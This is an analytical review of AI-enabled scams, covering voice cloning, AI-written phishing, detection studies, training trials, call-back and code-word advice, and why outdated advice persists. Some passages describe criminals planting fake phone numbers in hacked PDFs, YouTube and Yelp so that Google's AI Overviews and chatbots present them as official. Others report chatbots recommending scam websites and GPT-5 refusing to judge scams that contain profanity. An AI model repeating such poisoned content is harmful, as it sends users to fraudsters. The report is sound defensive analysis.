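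Criminals were faking kidnappings by phone long before voice cloning was cheap, often with an accomplice who screamed or sobbed. Frank on Fraud's *No One Believes She Was Victim Of An AI Clone Scam* describes another mother whose account people online did not believe. A moderator of a Reddit forum about scams argued that many people sound alike over the phone because it carries only a narrow range of sound, and that panic leads people to misidentify voices. The experiments by Barrington and colleagues lend this some support. Their listeners were calm and had clear recordings, yet they typically mistook two people with similar voices for the same person in about one pair in nine. If a gang with a sobbing accomplice called 1,000 parents and only one in 100 made that mistake, ten parents would sincerely remember hearing their own child.

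A missing recording does not show that the voice was human, either. Few people record their calls, so a cloned voice would usually leave no more evidence than a human accomplice would. The evidence is much better in some cases, such as the call that thousands of New Hampshire voters received in January 2024, in which a clone of President Biden's voice told them not to vote in the primary. Barrington and colleagues recount that a magician made the recording for $150 with a commercial cloning service. The call was meant to influence an election, not to steal money, but it shows that an amateur could clone a voice and use it on a large scale.

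Some criminals use AI voices without imitating anyone. Vijay Balasubramaniyan, the expert who told AARP about the three seconds of audio, runs a company that sells protection against voice fraud. His team had been listening in on a scam call center in West Africa for years when, in 2024, AI-generated voices replaced those of its 12 employees. These callers posed as strangers, so victims had no familiar voice to compare them with.

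## How well people detect AI-written messages, and whether teaching helps

Jean, the retired teacher with the email from her "nephew", could have asked whether a chatbot wrote it, whether it was a scam, and whether to send the money. Studies of AI-written messages often test one of these questions and draw conclusions about another. According to *SoK*, research on how people respond to AI-written phishing tends to stop once participants have judged who wrote a message, how credible it is or whether it is phishing. Those judgments don't show whether they would have clicked, typed in a password or paid.

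### Why recognizing AI text may not reveal a scam

Honest people also use chatbots, so an AI-written message is not necessarily a scam. In a hypothetical example, someone receives 900 genuine messages and 100 scams, and AI wrote 300 of the genuine messages and 60 of the scams. A reader who recognized AI text perfectly would flag 360 messages, of which 60 (17%) would be scams. Of the 640 unflagged messages, 40 (6%) would be scams. If honest senders used AI as often as fraudsters, both figures would be 10%, and knowing whether AI wrote a message would not help identify scams.

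Most readers are far from perfect at recognizing AI-written text. *Is it Cake or is it AI?* (2026), a review of recent experiments, includes one in which 63 university lecturers recognized 57% of AI-written academic texts and 64% of human-written ones. With that accuracy, the reader in the example would flag 436 messages, of which 11% would be scams, barely more than the original 10%.

Signs of AI could even be reassuring in some settings. AI wrote an estimated 14% of the business email compromise messages that Barracuda caught in April 2025. If honest colleagues and suppliers used AI for more than 14% of their emails, a business email that sounded like a chatbot was slightly less likely than average to be this kind of fraud.

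In *Can Humans Tell?*, Loth, Kappes and Pahl (2026) had 1,054 people rate news items on one scale from machine to human and on another from fake to legitimate. They measured authorship and truthfulness separately because an AI-written summary of a true story isn't misinformation. The AI items came from six models, including GPT-4o. Average ratings for AI-written and human-written items hardly differed on either scale.

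This evidence is weaker than the number of participants suggests. About 98% of the items were AI-written, so the comparison probably uses only about 46 ratings of human-written items. The study's totals are also inconsistent, because it reports 2,318 judgments but says each participant rated at least five items, which would make at least 5,270.

People who said they were more familiar with fake news judged authorship more accurately, with a correlation of 0.35. But when nearly every item is machine-written, a person who suspects every item will score well, so the correlation could reflect suspicion instead of skill.

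### Guessing who wrote a profile

Jakesch, Hancock and Naaman (2022), in *Human heuristics for AI-generated language are flawed*, ran six experiments with 4,600 people. Participants read short self-descriptions like those on professional, dating and home-rental websites. Real users wrote some of them, and GPT-3-generation language models, which preceded ChatGPT, wrote the others. In the three main experiments, participants correctly judged whether a person or a model had written a description 50% to 52% of the time, about the rate expected from guessing. Those who earned money for correct answers scored 51.6%, and those told the right answer after each guess scored 51.2%.

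The participants agreed with one another more often than random guessing would explain, so they must have shared some mistaken ideas. They associated family stories and the word "I" with human authors, although human-written and AI-written profiles contained them about equally often. They also tended to see grammatical problems as a sign of AI. A separate group of readers found such problems in 19.6% of the human-written profiles and 14.8% of the AI-written ones, so these problems were weak evidence of a human author.

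An AI system could exploit these ideas. The researchers trained software to predict which profiles people would take for human-written, then used it to select from the AI-written ones. Participants called 65.7% of the selected profiles human, compared with 51.7% of the profiles humans had written. This method did not require the language model to write any better.

The AI-written profiles contained some useful clues. The separate group of readers had marked 12.7% of them as repetitive, compared with 7.1% of the human-written ones. One rule labeled a profile as AI-written if at least a third of its readers found it repetitive or nonsensical, and it was right 58.8% of the time. So people may do better when they look for particular flaws than when they guess whether AI wrote a profile. But these were the flaws of models from 2022 or earlier, and a public list of them would have gone out of date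 quickly.

### Readers who use chatbots every day

Some people are much better than others at detecting AI-written text. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026), a study of Amazon reviews that accuse books of being AI-written, notes that people who use language models daily for writing can identify AI-written nonfiction with high accuracy. It cites an experiment in which annotators judged 300 English articles and explained each decision in a paragraph. The AI articles came from GPT-4o, Claude and o1, and some were reworded to hide their origin. The majority vote of five frequent users, who had received no special training, was wrong about only one article.

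An article has many more sentences to judge than a dating profile, and the annotators knew chatbots' habits from experience, including the words they overuse, and had to justify every answer. Better incentives alone are unlikely to explain the difference, since money barely helped participants in Jakesch and colleagues' experiments. Knowing the subject may not be enough either. In another experiment reviewed in *Is it Cake or is it AI?*, 45 psychologists and psychotherapists could not tell AI-written mental health advice from advice written by experts.

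The rate of one error in 300 also depends on combining the readers' votes. Five readers who were each right 93% of the time would do about as well by voting together, if their errors were independent. Someone reading email at home has no panel to consult, and most scam texts are much shorter than an article. A reader who could recognize AI text from a single sentence would still have to work out whether the sender was honest.

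### Finding scams when AI wrote everything

People can sometimes recognize a scam even when its authorship gives them no clue. In *Nebulon Enterprise Simulated Threats for Phishing Research (NEST-Phish)*, Winokur, Treiman and colleagues (2026) used ChatGPT 5.2 to help write both phishing and legitimate emails for an invented energy company, in pairs with the same subject and a similar tone. Thirty Americans then sorted the emails. The analysis covered 146 emails, 69 (47%) of them phishing.

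Participants caught 74.7% of the phishing emails and wrongly flagged 11.2% of the legitimate ones. This gives a sensitivity of 1.9, far higher than in the authorship experiments.

| What people had to identify | Correctly flagged | Wrongly flagged | Sensitivity (d′) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-written profiles | 48% | 48% | 0.0 |
| AI-written profiles selected to seem human | 34% | 48% | –0.4 |
| AI-written academic texts, judged by lecturers | 57% | 36% | 0.5 |
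| Phishing among AI-written work emails | 75% | 11% | 1.9 |

The d′ score of 1.9 is probably better than most people would manage with real email. Every participant had just completed a short training module, and no untrained group took the test for comparison. The researchers had also deliberately put familiar signs in the emails. Urgent language appeared in 62% of the phishing emails and 10% of the legitimate ones, so flagging every urgent email would have given a d′ of 1.6. Participants scored only slightly higher after learning about nine signs, and a real fraudster could leave out the urgency. The analysis also excluded 23 emails with contradictory or confusing clues, which real scams can contain too.

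Generic greetings and grammatical errors were two of the nine signs in the training. Generic greetings appeared in 61% of the phishing emails and 46% of the legitimate ones, a likelihood ratio of only 1.3. Grammatical errors hardly appeared, because the researchers wanted the emails to be realistic.

Familiar signs also led people to reject legitimate emails. With each additional sign, such as a link or a deadline, participants' odds of classifying a legitimate email correctly fell by about a third. Ordinary work emails often contain several of these signs.

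Scams are also much rarer in real inboxes than in this test. Bethany, Galiopoulos and colleagues (2024) report in *Lateral Phishing With Large Language Models* that a large university delivered about 30 million emails in 90 days and later removed 40,944 as phishing, or about one in 740. If employees there judged every email as accurately as the 30 participants did, they would wrongly flag about 110 legitimate emails for every scam they caught. In practice, they would soon stop checking their email so closely. In Loth and colleagues' study, people rating news improved over the first 15 to 20 items, then got worse after about 30 and increasingly called items fake.

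### Phishing written by AI and by people

Bethany and colleagues also tested how often staff at that university fell for phishing emails written by AI and by a person. GPT-4 and a communications professional each wrote three emails, one on each of three topics, from the same instructions. The researchers lightly edited the professional's emails to match GPT-4's in sender, subject, personalization and urgency. Each of 9,129 employees received one of the six emails, which appeared to come from inside the university.

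| Topic of the email | Clicked, written by a person | Clicked, written by GPT-4 | Share of all clickers who then entered data |
|---|---|---|---|
| A supervisor's request about professional development | 21.7% | 21.3% | 50% |
| Eyewear for a coming solar eclipse | 6.7% | 10.3% | 39% |
| A remote job offer | 4.5% | 4.8% | 23% |

Overall, 12.2% of employees clicked on GPT-4's emails and 10.9% clicked on the professional's. The paper marks this difference as statistically significant, but its test statistic of 1.84 is just below the usual threshold of 1.96. The difference also comes entirely from the eclipse emails. On the other two topics combined, about 13% of employees clicked on each writer's emails. Each writer had only one email per topic, so the professional may just have written a weak one about the eclipse.

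The apparent sender and the subject affected clicks much more than whether a person or an AI wrote the message. Employees clicked on a supervisor's request more than four times as often as on a job offer from a stranger.

Other trials also found small or uncertain differences. At the German university, the generic emails by a person and by AI did about equally well, though they were about different subjects. *A Large-Scale Study* describes a trial with 36,699 recipients in which AI-written emails sometimes did better than traditional ones. At some companies, mostly smaller ones, more than 30% of recipients clicked. In *Assessing AI-Generated vs. Human-Authored Spear Phishing SMS Attacks* (2024), a pilot with 25 people, participants said they would probably click on 28.0% of personalized texts by GPT-4 and 21.3% of those by students. The true difference could plausibly have favored either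 GPT-4 or the students.

AI therefore seems to write generic phishing about as well as a competent person. Criminals who could not write that well themselves have the most to gain from this, but these trials did not compare AI's messages with theirs. The trials at the two universities also sent only simulated phishing, so they can't show how often employees would have rejected genuine messages.

### Between a judgment and a loss

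Trials that count only clicks can exaggerate how dangerous one email is compared with another, because not everyone who clicks goes on to enter data. At the American university, half of those who clicked on the supervisor's link entered data on the fake page, but fewer than a quarter of those who clicked on the job offer did. Some people may have clicked out of curiosity and stopped when the page asked for a password.

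The university sent staff weekly security advice that included watching for suspicious grammar. After the experiment, Bethany and colleagues sent a questionnaire to the 463 people who had entered data, and 34 completed it. Only one reported not scrutinizing the email. Some had looked for typos and misspellings, and many had examined the sender's address. On a scale from 1 to 5, they gave an average of 4.77 to the statement that the internal address had influenced their decision to trust the email.

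This looks like false reassurance, but people who have just failed a test may exaggerate how careful they were, and 34 volunteers may not be typical. The questionnaire also went only to people who had entered data. If those who ignored the email checked for typos just as often, checking may have done no harm.

People may also recognize a risk and take it anyway. About a third or more of the workers surveyed for *Engineered Persuasion* chose to open the link in emails they knew were phishing, though some may have been describing what they would do if they didn't know. *SoK* cites stronger evidence from phone scams in which an AI system talked with each target. About half of the targets disclosed sensitive information, including one third despite a clear warning.

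### Whether training reduces clicks

Training people to recognize AI text has had little success. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* cites research in which training raised accuracy on GPT-3's writing to only about 55%. General security training may not help people recognize AI-generated voices either. Among the listeners tested by Bhatti and colleagues, those who had taken part in a security awareness program misclassified an average of 9.6 of 16 clips, only slightly fewer than the average for all listeners.

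Phishing training has better reported results, but they are hard to interpret without a comparison group. *Social Engineering Attacks* (2026), a review of research on how criminals manipulate people, cites a program that used fake phishing emails and reported reductions in vulnerability of up to 50%. The choice of email can change the click rate by more than that. At the American university, an employer who tested staff first with the supervisor's email and later with the eclipse email would have seen the click rate fall by 61%, even with no training.

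Click rates at the German university were also lower after earlier training. In 2024, 5.3% of academic staff and 7.0% of other staff clicked on fake password emails. A similar email in the later experiment had a click rate of 4.1%. The researchers suggest that employees may have become more aware, but note that more people may have been on vacation or had inactive accounts. The warning a week before the later emails may also have reduced clicks.

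Random assignment avoids most of these problems. A trial at UC San Diego Health, published in 2025, assigned more than 19,500 employees to different kinds of training or to none and sent them ten fake phishing campaigns over eight months. When employees in the training groups clicked on a link, they saw a lesson about phishing. Trained employees fell for the fake emails only 1.7 percentage points less often than untrained employees. How recently employees had taken their annual security course made no significant difference. Employees spent a minute or less on the lesson about three quarters of the time.

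*Content, Nudges and Incentives* (2024), a study at a different company, found that such training worked mainly by reminding employees of the threat, and that they rarely read the material. If that is also true of the public, a short reminder that scams are common might do about as much good as a list of warning signs. It also wouldn't imply that a message without those signs is safe.

Trials like the one in San Diego measure how often people fall for fake phishing, so fewer clicks could reflect either skill or general suspicion. The experiments in Kenya and India included genuine messages, which made it possible to distinguish the two. The Kenyan tips mainly raised suspicion, while the Indian training game taught a skill that lasted at least three weeks. The game may have taught more because it takes more time and effort than a web page. Its results are a poor guide to what a poster or leaflet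 can achieve.

### What workplace results suggest about the public

Most phishing trials take place at work, usually at a single employer. *Different Seas Different Phishes* (2025) covers 36 organizations, which received 68,743 fake phishing emails over 45 months, and notes that some other studies tested only universities. Even a broad sample of workplaces leaves out most retired people and provides little evidence about long-running romance or investment scams.

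Employees have some advantages over people at home. They know roughly how their employer communicates, they can forward a strange email to the IT department, and their manager can require them to finish a course, which a public body cannot do with its readers. But somebody who looks up advice because of a worrying message has a better reason to read it than an employee who has just failed a test.

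Training that slightly reduces how many employees click on phishing emails may do little to protect a company, because one stolen password may be enough for a criminal to get into its systems. Suppose that 10% of a company's 100 employees would click on a phishing email, and that training reduces this to 8.3%. At least one employee will almost certainly still click.

A public campaign might be worthwhile even if its effect on each person was as small as in San Diego. With that effect, if a million people received a scam, 17,000 fewer would click, and some of them would keep money they would otherwise have lost. Whether the campaign is worthwhile depends on the effect carrying over to people at home, and on how many genuine messages it leads them to ignore.

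## Advice to verify through another channel, and where it fails

Jean could have ignored the details of the email from her "nephew" and phoned Tom. This is a separate-channel check, which means confirming a request through contact details that did not come from the request. Instead of replying to the email, she would have called the number in her own address book and asked Tom whether he needed £640. The criminal controls Tom's email account and can imitate his voice, but would also have to take over his phone to defeat the check.

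If everyone who skips the check pays, then:

*share of scams that succeed = 1 − (share of people who check × share of checks that reach the real person)*

Suppose 30% of people check and 98% of their checks reach the real person. The scam then succeeds with 71% of people. Making every check reach the right person would lower that only to 70%, but getting twice as many people to check would lower it to 41%. A more convincing email can persuade people that they don't need to check, so the advice works best if people follow it for every request for money, not just the suspicious ones.

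Verifying through another channel confirms who is asking, but not whether they are honest. A romance scam victim who calls their partner's usual number will reach the scammer, and an investor who phones a fake trading platform will reach the people who run it. Investors need information from outside the firm. Scamwatch, an Australian government service, refers them to the financial regulator's website.

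### Calling back and dialing 159

Calling back works if people already have the right number and the organization answers it. Both are less likely in an emergency. One expert told AARP that a person who needs a customer service number is often "anxious, nervous and working quickly".

In Britain, a bank customer who gets a suspicious call can hang up, dial the short, memorable number 159 and pick their bank from an automated menu. Staff then say whether the call was genuine, according to Which?'s *New Nationwide call checker tool*. The line opened in September 2021. Stop Scams UK's *159 passes one million calls* reports more than 1,600 calls a day and says the participating banks hold 99.2% of British current accounts.

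People clearly use the 159 line, but the number of calls doesn't show how many callers had been talking to a criminal, and it leaves out victims who never thought of calling. When the service was new, Which? warned that many people would not know they had been scammed until it was too late. A few phone companies had still not connected to 159 when Stop Scams UK announced the millionth call. The line is for dealing with criminals who impersonate banks and, according to MoneyWeek's *159*, was not set up for pension or investment scams.

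Some banks let customers check a call in their banking app. Nationwide's app shows either the name of the employee on the line or "You're not on a call with us." Monzo told Which? that since 2023 customers had reported more than 18,000 attempted frauds identified through its version. A scammer could claim that calls from the fraud team don't appear in the app, and a frightened customer might believe it. Revolut's and Starling's designs rely less on customers remembering to check. Revolut's app detects that the customer is on a call and shows whether the caller is from Revolut, and Starling's shows the call's status on the payment screen, which a customer has to open to send money.

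### Family code words

A code word works only if the criminal doesn't know it, the real relative remembers it, and the person who answers the phone asks for it. The last condition may be the hardest to meet. Jennifer DeStefano, the Arizona mother who heard what sounded like her daughter crying, asked US senators how often anyone had stopped a desperate relative to check who they were. "The answer is, more than likely, never," she wrote in testimony quoted by Scientific American's *Defend Yourself against AI Impostor Scams with a Safe Word*. The Independent's *AI voice cloning scam warning issued by bank* reports a 2024 survey of more than 3,000 people in Britain, in which 8% said they would send the money even if the call seemed strange.

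Few families seem to have a code word. *'Coffee with mayo and onions'*, from the Dutch bank ABN AMRO, describes a survey the bank commissioned of more than 1,000 people who help someone else with online banking. One in six had agreed on a code word with that person, and half planned to. Helpers probably think about fraud more than most people do, so the share in the general population may be lower. The survey doesn't show how many of those with a code word would remember it, or ask for it, during a frightening call.

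ABN AMRO tells people that a caller who doesn't know the password is a scammer. That is too strong, because real relatives sometimes forget it, especially after an accident or an arrest. Suppose a call has a 10% chance of being a scam, a real relative forgets the password 20% of the time, and a scammer guesses or steals it 1% of the time. A correct password lowers the chance of a scam to about 0.1%, but a wrong one raises it to only about 35%. A wrong answer is therefore a good reason to hang up and call the relative's usual number, but not to refuse help without checking.

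Starling Bank's *Safe Phrases* recommends sharing the phrase in person, keeping it off digital devices and changing it occasionally. The first two steps protect it from someone who has broken into an email account, as Tom's criminal did. Changing it may do more harm than good, since the family may forget the new phrase. The National Cybersecurity Alliance, an American nonprofit, suggests practicing the word and testing it regularly, which should make people more likely to remember it and to ask for it.

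### How people find the "known" number

Bob Sullivan, who hosts AARP's podcast about fraud, has often told listeners to hang up and call back on a number they know is valid. In a 2023 episode about a fake Amazon number that appeared in a Google search, he asked how anyone is supposed to find a valid number. American agencies give different answers.

| Publisher | How to find the real organization | Advice about search engines |
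|---|---|---|
| CISA, page online in June 2025 | Get the contact details from the company's website | Search for the site, or type its address if sure of it |
| FTC (2025) | Type a known address, or call the number on a bill | Don't assume a number in the results is real; scroll down to the unpaid results |
| FBI, July 2026 | Type the address of its complaint site, www.ic3.gov | Don't use one; if you do, avoid sponsored results |

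The FBI's advice and CISA's conflict less than they seem to. The FBI is directing people to a single site, so it can print the address, while CISA has to advise people about every company they might deal with. But someone who has read both could reasonably wonder whether searching is safe.

The FBI has good reason to advise people to type the address of its complaint site. Criminals have built a copy of the site and promoted it with AI-generated videos of a senior FBI official. The copy asks for a name, phone number, email address, type of scam and amount lost, then promises that someone will be in touch. Typing the address avoids the copy if people remember it and spell it correctly, but a saved bookmark is safer. CISA illustrates the habit with Omar, a shopper who was caught by a phishing email and now always types a retailer's address, but his story isn't evidence of how many real people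 do this.

The FBI and the FTC warn about paid search results, which criminals have long abused. WaterISAC's *Cyber Criminals Impersonating Brands Using Search Engine Advertisement Services to Defraud Users* describes an earlier FBI warning about ads at the top of search results that led to exact copies of a company's website. Avoiding the ads no longer solves the problem, because criminals now put fake phone numbers in the unpaid results too.

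### Fake numbers in search results and AI answers

*Travel scammers are tricking Google's AI bots with fake search results* (Couch-Friedman, 2026) describes how Marcia Hannon tried to change flights for six travelers in their 70s and 80s. The number on their Swiss International Air Lines tickets was disconnected, and the airline's website put her behind 47 people in a chat queue that didn't move for over an hour. She searched Google, called the number it displayed and reached someone immediately. The "agent" emailed her a form with the Swiss logo, which she signed. A company unrelated to the airline then tried to charge her card $4,500, but American Express flagged the charge as suspicious and did not approve it.

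Couch-Friedman explains that criminals break into the websites of universities, charities and government bodies and publish PDF files there containing fake customer service numbers. The files are hidden from the sites' administrators but written so that Google's software will pick them up. Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above the ordinary search results, then present the numbers as official. People who have learned to trust addresses ending in .gov or .edu may find these pages especially convincing.

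In 2025 a business owner named Alex Rivlin called a number from an AI Overview to book a shuttle for a Royal Caribbean cruise and gave his card details to scammers, according to Android Authority. Gizmodo reports that the security company Aurascape found criminals also plant numbers on YouTube and Yelp for chatbots to repeat. *Looking For A Business On Google Maps?* (Williams, 2026) reports that criminals have added AI-generated images with fake phone numbers to business listings on Google Maps.

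Israeli researchers have detected such campaigns against 374 brands, including the banks Chase, Citi and Wells Fargo, according to Globes' *Israeli experts uncover AI scam as tech giants deny liability* (2026). The criminals put emojis and unusual characters in the phone numbers to get past filters, and AI systems can keep using archived copies after a website deletes the original. When the researchers reported this, Google said misleading AI output was "out of scope" for its program that rewards people for finding security flaws. OpenAI closed their report as "not reproducible" because its models' answers vary. Google does have a form for reporting fake support numbers, and it told WIRED that its protections were "highly effective" at keeping scams out of AI Overviews, according to Moneywise.

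Hannon and Rivlin were looking for help, not checking a suspicious message, when a search led them to a criminal who had never contacted them. The same could happen to someone verifying a genuine message. Suppose 1,000 people search for their bank's number after a worrying text, 100 of the texts are scams, and 1% of the searches lead to a fake number. The check protects 99 of the 100 people with scam texts, but it sends nine people with genuine texts to a criminal. Searching is still much better than calling the number in the text, and using the number on a bank card or bill, or calling 159, is better again. The 1% is invented, and these cases can't show the real figure.

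### Chatbots and web addresses

Netcraft's *Large Language Models (LLMs) Are Falling for Phishing Scams* reports a test in which researchers asked OpenAI's GPT-4.1 models where to log in to 50 brands. The answers contained 97 different domains (the main part of a web address). The right brand owned 64 of them, unrelated businesses owned five, and 28 were unregistered or inactive, so a criminal might be able to acquire them.

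Netcraft, which sells protection against phishing, found that over a third of the different domains chatbots suggested for login pages were outside the brand's control. It concludes that over a third of users could end up at such an address, but that doesn't follow, because it counted each domain once, however often the models suggested it. If the models usually gave the right address and made a different mistake each time they were wrong, far fewer than a third of users would be sent to a wrong one. More worryingly, the AI search engine Perplexity put a fake page at the top of its answer when asked for the Wells Fargo login page.

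Newer chatbots still send people to risky websites. Landymore (2026), in *AI Chatbots Won't Stop Recommending Scam Websites to People Trying to Shop*, describes a November 2026 test in which the company Podqi asked chatbots about shopping for 151 brands. Perplexity showed risky sites in 15% of its answers, ChatGPT in 8% and Gemini in 4%. The chatbots recommended the risky site in 57% of the answers that showed one, and warned the shopper away in only 9%. The risky sites were shops that impersonated retailers or sold knockoffs, so the rates may not apply to bank login pages. Results were worse for smaller brands in both tests, which should concern customers of small banks.

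### Asking a chatbot whether a message is a scam

Pasting a message into a chatbot to check whether it is a scam still relies on recognizing scams, but software does it instead of the reader. The chatbot may have been trained on far more examples of scams than the reader has seen, but its answer still depends on text that a criminal may have written.

Topcuoglu, Akhavani and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Evaluating the Performance of Generative AI Models for Scam Detection*, tested nine language models on 2,742 messages from Reddit, Google Images and paid volunteers. The best model, OpenAI's o1, recognized 927 (90%) of the 1,026 scams that the researchers had sorted by type. It caught 120 of 121 package delivery scams but only 67 of 92 fake shops.

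o1 did much worse with genuine messages. It cleared only 58% of the 645 tested and called the rest scams or "uncertain". The study doesn't report how many fell into each group, but its other figures imply that o1 wrongly answered "uncertain" only about 130 times, so it must have called many genuine messages scams. Allowing for some answers missing from the published totals, the false alarm rate was between about 10% and 42%.

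How much this matters depends on which messages people ask about. The table uses o1's 92% detection rate across all the scams in the test.

| Share of checked messages that are scams | Chance that a flagged message is a scam, with 10% false alarms | The same, with 42% false alarms | Chance that a cleared message is a scam |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 51% | 20% | At most 1.4% |
| 50% | 90% | 69% | At most 12% |

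Someone who checks every message with a chatbot would get so many false alarms that they might start ignoring its warnings, or might delete a real fraud alert from their bank. The warnings are more useful to someone who asks only about messages they already suspect, but that person should be less reassured when the chatbot clears one.

Even the researchers could not classify 802 of the messages without more information, such as the sender's address. A phone call can reliably settle such cases, but no chatbot can do so from the text alone, however good it becomes.

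Topcuoglu and colleagues also gave the models a list of common signs of a scam, including poor grammar and spelling. The list made o1 slightly more likely to label messages as scams, much as the Kenyan tips made people more suspicious without improving their judgment. With the list, o1 caught 93% of scams and cleared 55% of genuine messages. But the list greatly helped Llama 3.1 8B, a small model that had been calling nearly everything a scam. The share of genuine messages it cleared rose from 3% to 42%, while the share of scams it caught fell only from 96% to 92%.

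OpenAI's o1 dates from 2024, and newer models have had mixed results. *Read This Paper to Get $50 Million* (2026) asked four models, as an ordinary user might, whether a text looked like a scam. GPT-5 missed 18.8% of the scams. Llama 3.3 missed 6.9% and wrongly flagged only 0.5% of genuine messages, while a model trained to detect fraud wrongly flagged 60.2% of them. The genuine messages came from casual conversations, which look nothing like a bank's fraud alert. The models had most trouble with "wrong number" texts, in which a stranger starts a friendly conversation, perhaps because the first message contains nothing fraudulent. GPT-5 also refused to judge almost 4% of the scams because of content such as profanity, so scammers might avoid detection by including profanity in their messages.

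Two other tests offer better evidence about false alarms. *An Explainable Agentic System for Detection of Conversational Scams with Summary-Based Memory* (2026) tested a purpose-built detector on 76 genuine conversations that resembled scams, such as real bank alerts and relatives asking for help. The detector wrongly flagged five (6.6%), though with so few conversations the true rate could be anywhere from 3% to 15%. In *An LLM-based Chain-of-Response Counter-Scam System* (2026), Google's Gemini mistook 351 genuine messages for scams, apparently out of 1,426, while another commercial model mistook 38. Chatbots can therefore differ greatly as scam checkers, and users can't easily tell which is better.

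Some banks now recommend AI checkers to their customers. Metro Bank's, run by the company Ask Silver, accepts a photo or screenshot of a suspicious message over WhatsApp. Starling added a tool for detecting romance scams to its AI assistant (*New AI feature detects romance scammers, investment heists and deepfake phishing attempts*, 2026). An outside opinion may be most useful in a long romance scam, where there is no trusted number to call. Nationwide's members can instead discuss a payment with trained staff by phone or in a branch, which Nationwide estimates prevents £300,000 in losses a month.

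People also ask chatbots for general security advice. In *Learned, Lagged, LLM-splained*, Prakash, Lee and colleagues (2024) asked GPT, Gemini and Llama models 900 common questions. The models handled general knowledge well, but they gave outdated guidance on passwords and often failed to mention that a phishing site can have the secure connection that the browser padlock represents. They also recommended VPNs as protection against phishing, but a VPN only hides a user's internet traffic from others on the network and doesn't stop a password from reaching a fake bank site. Those models are now several generations old, and the newer tests of scam detection and web addresses don't show whether today's chatbots still give such advice.

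### Protections that need no judgment

Some protections work even if the victim believes everything the criminal says. A passkey replaces a password with a secret key stored on the user's phone or computer. The device creates a separate key for each website and uses it only there, so a fake site gets nothing it can use, however convincing it looks. Codes sent by text message don't offer this protection. CISA, NSA, FBI and MS-ISAC's *Phishing Guidance* describes fake login pages that collect a password and a six-digit code, which the criminal then enters on the real site. According to TechTarget's *CISA, NSA, FBI publish phishing guidance*, the agencies' recommendations for organizations include logins based on FIDO, the standard behind passkeys.

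A password manager gives a weaker form of the same protection. It fills in a password only at the web address where the user saved it, but a user who thinks the software is broken can copy the password onto a fake page by hand.

| Protection | What it can stop | What it leaves untouched |
|---|---|---|
| Passkey | Fake login pages | Payments the victim chooses to make; accounts that still accept a password |
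| Password manager | Fake login pages, if the user doesn't override it | Payments the victim chooses to make; scams by phone |
| Payment delay | Transfers made in a panic | Scams in which the victim's trust outlasts the delay |
| Approval by a trusted contact | Large transfers that the contact finds suspicious | Smaller payments; scams that also fool the contact |
| Blocking the banking app while someone controls the phone remotely | Criminals who operate the victim's phone | Transfers the victim makes alone |

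Passkeys and password managers don't directly prevent investment fraud, the largest source of losses in the FBI's AI-related complaints, because investors usually send the money themselves. But they can help prevent scams that rely on stolen passwords. If the criminal got into Tom's email with a stolen password, a passkey could have prevented that, and Jean would have received the request from an unfamiliar address.

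Payment delays vary too much to judge as a group. Monzo lets customers cancel a transfer for 10 to 60 seconds after sending it, which gives them time to notice a wrong amount but rarely to realise the payment is a scam. Revolut can delay larger transfers by an hour when the customer is away from a known location. An hour might save someone panicking about a fake bank emergency, especially if they use it to call the bank. It would do little for someone who has trusted a romance scammer for weeks, or for Jean, who has three days to pay and no reason to reconsider.

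Monzo also lets customers nominate a friend or relative who must approve large transfers. If Jean had nominated Tom and £640 had been above her limit, her bank would have asked him to approve a payment for his own apartment in Porto.

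## Why outdated advice stays in circulation

Publishers rarely review security advice once it is online. Neil, Sri Ramulu and colleagues (2023), in *Who Comes Up with this Stuff?*, interviewed 21 people who write such advice: 12 freelancers, six university staff and three people in industry. Most of them gathered information, drafted the advice with help from colleagues, sent it to senior staff for approval and published it. If the advice needed an update, they repeated these steps.

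Sixteen of the 21 said they revised advice in response to attacks or new kinds of fraud. Only four mentioned removing or playing down advice about obsolete technology, and most said little about what they left out. One university writer thought somebody should be checking that old pages were still current, and called this "an area that we're not really that good at".

Advice to look for spelling mistakes is especially likely to survive this way of working. A wave of fraud gives a writer a reason to add a paragraph, but scammers' grammar improved without any single incident to prompt a revision. A writer who does respond to AI may add a warning about it and leave the old advice about typos in place, which can produce conflicting documents like CISA's.

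Experts may not be much help in deciding which advice to cut. Neil and colleagues cite an earlier evaluation of online security advice in which experts considered 89% of 374 pieces of advice useful. When asked for the top five things people should do, the experts named 118 between them. Almost any tip is useful to somebody, so usefulness is a poor way to choose a short list.

Experts also recommend precautions they don't take. *"No one can hack my mind" - 10 years later* (Ortloff, Tang and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 75 security experts. 80% of them rated it good advice not to open attachments from unknown senders, but only 11% followed it. They may know safer ways to open a file, or their jobs may require them to open such attachments, but the same could be true of many people they advise.

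### How advice spreads

Twenty of the 21 writers interviewed took material from outside sources, such as laws, technical standards and government web pages. They named 20 sources, only five of which came up in six or more interviews. A mistake in one source can spread to many pages, but a correction reaches a page only if its writer checks that source again.

Journalists also repeat old advice. The Hacklore Newsletter's *Holiday Travel Hacklore Update* (2026), from a campaign against outdated security advice, traces winter holiday stories in USA Today, Forbes and ZDNet to a Facebook post that was about nine months old. In the post, from March 2025, the US Transportation Security Administration warned travelers about airport Wi-Fi and USB charging ports. The newsletter also criticizes an article that gave everyday readers advice from a French government report meant for people such as senior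 officials, journalists and dissidents.

Copies of outdated advice can last a long time even if publishers review their pages fairly often. Suppose 500 organizations have copied a tip, and each year a fifth of those still using it rewrite the page and drop it. If nobody makes a new copy, 164 copies remain after five years and 54 after ten.

The interviews are limited evidence about scam advice to the public, because all the freelancers wrote for company employees and the interviews ended in March 2022, before ChatGPT existed. But ten of the 21 writers prioritized online fraud, and nothing about chatbots would make a writer more likely to delete old material.

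### The Dutch campaign

Publishers may keep advice even when they know that it doesn't work well. The Dutch government runs a security campaign with companies and nonprofits that tells people, among other things, to update their internet-connected devices, such as cameras and smart speakers, and to give them secure passwords. Researchers compared four common pieces of official advice on passwords and updates with the features of 40 such devices. No device supported all four, and only 13 supported at least two.

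In *All Sorts of Other Reasons to Do It*, Van Harten, Ganan and colleagues (2025) presented these findings to people who fund, run or advise on the campaign, or work in related organizations. They interviewed 13 people and then held a workshop with nine, including officials, regulators, a manufacturer and a consumer association. Everyone accepted the findings. Eight participants ranked three options before and after a discussion.

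| Option | First choice, before → after | Last choice, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Continue the campaign as it is | 3 → 2 | 2 → 0 |
| Adjust it and continue | 5 → 6 | 0 → 0 |
| Stop it | 0 → 0 | 6 → 8 |

Two people had ranked stopping second at first, but only because they thought it meant replacing the campaign with a new one.

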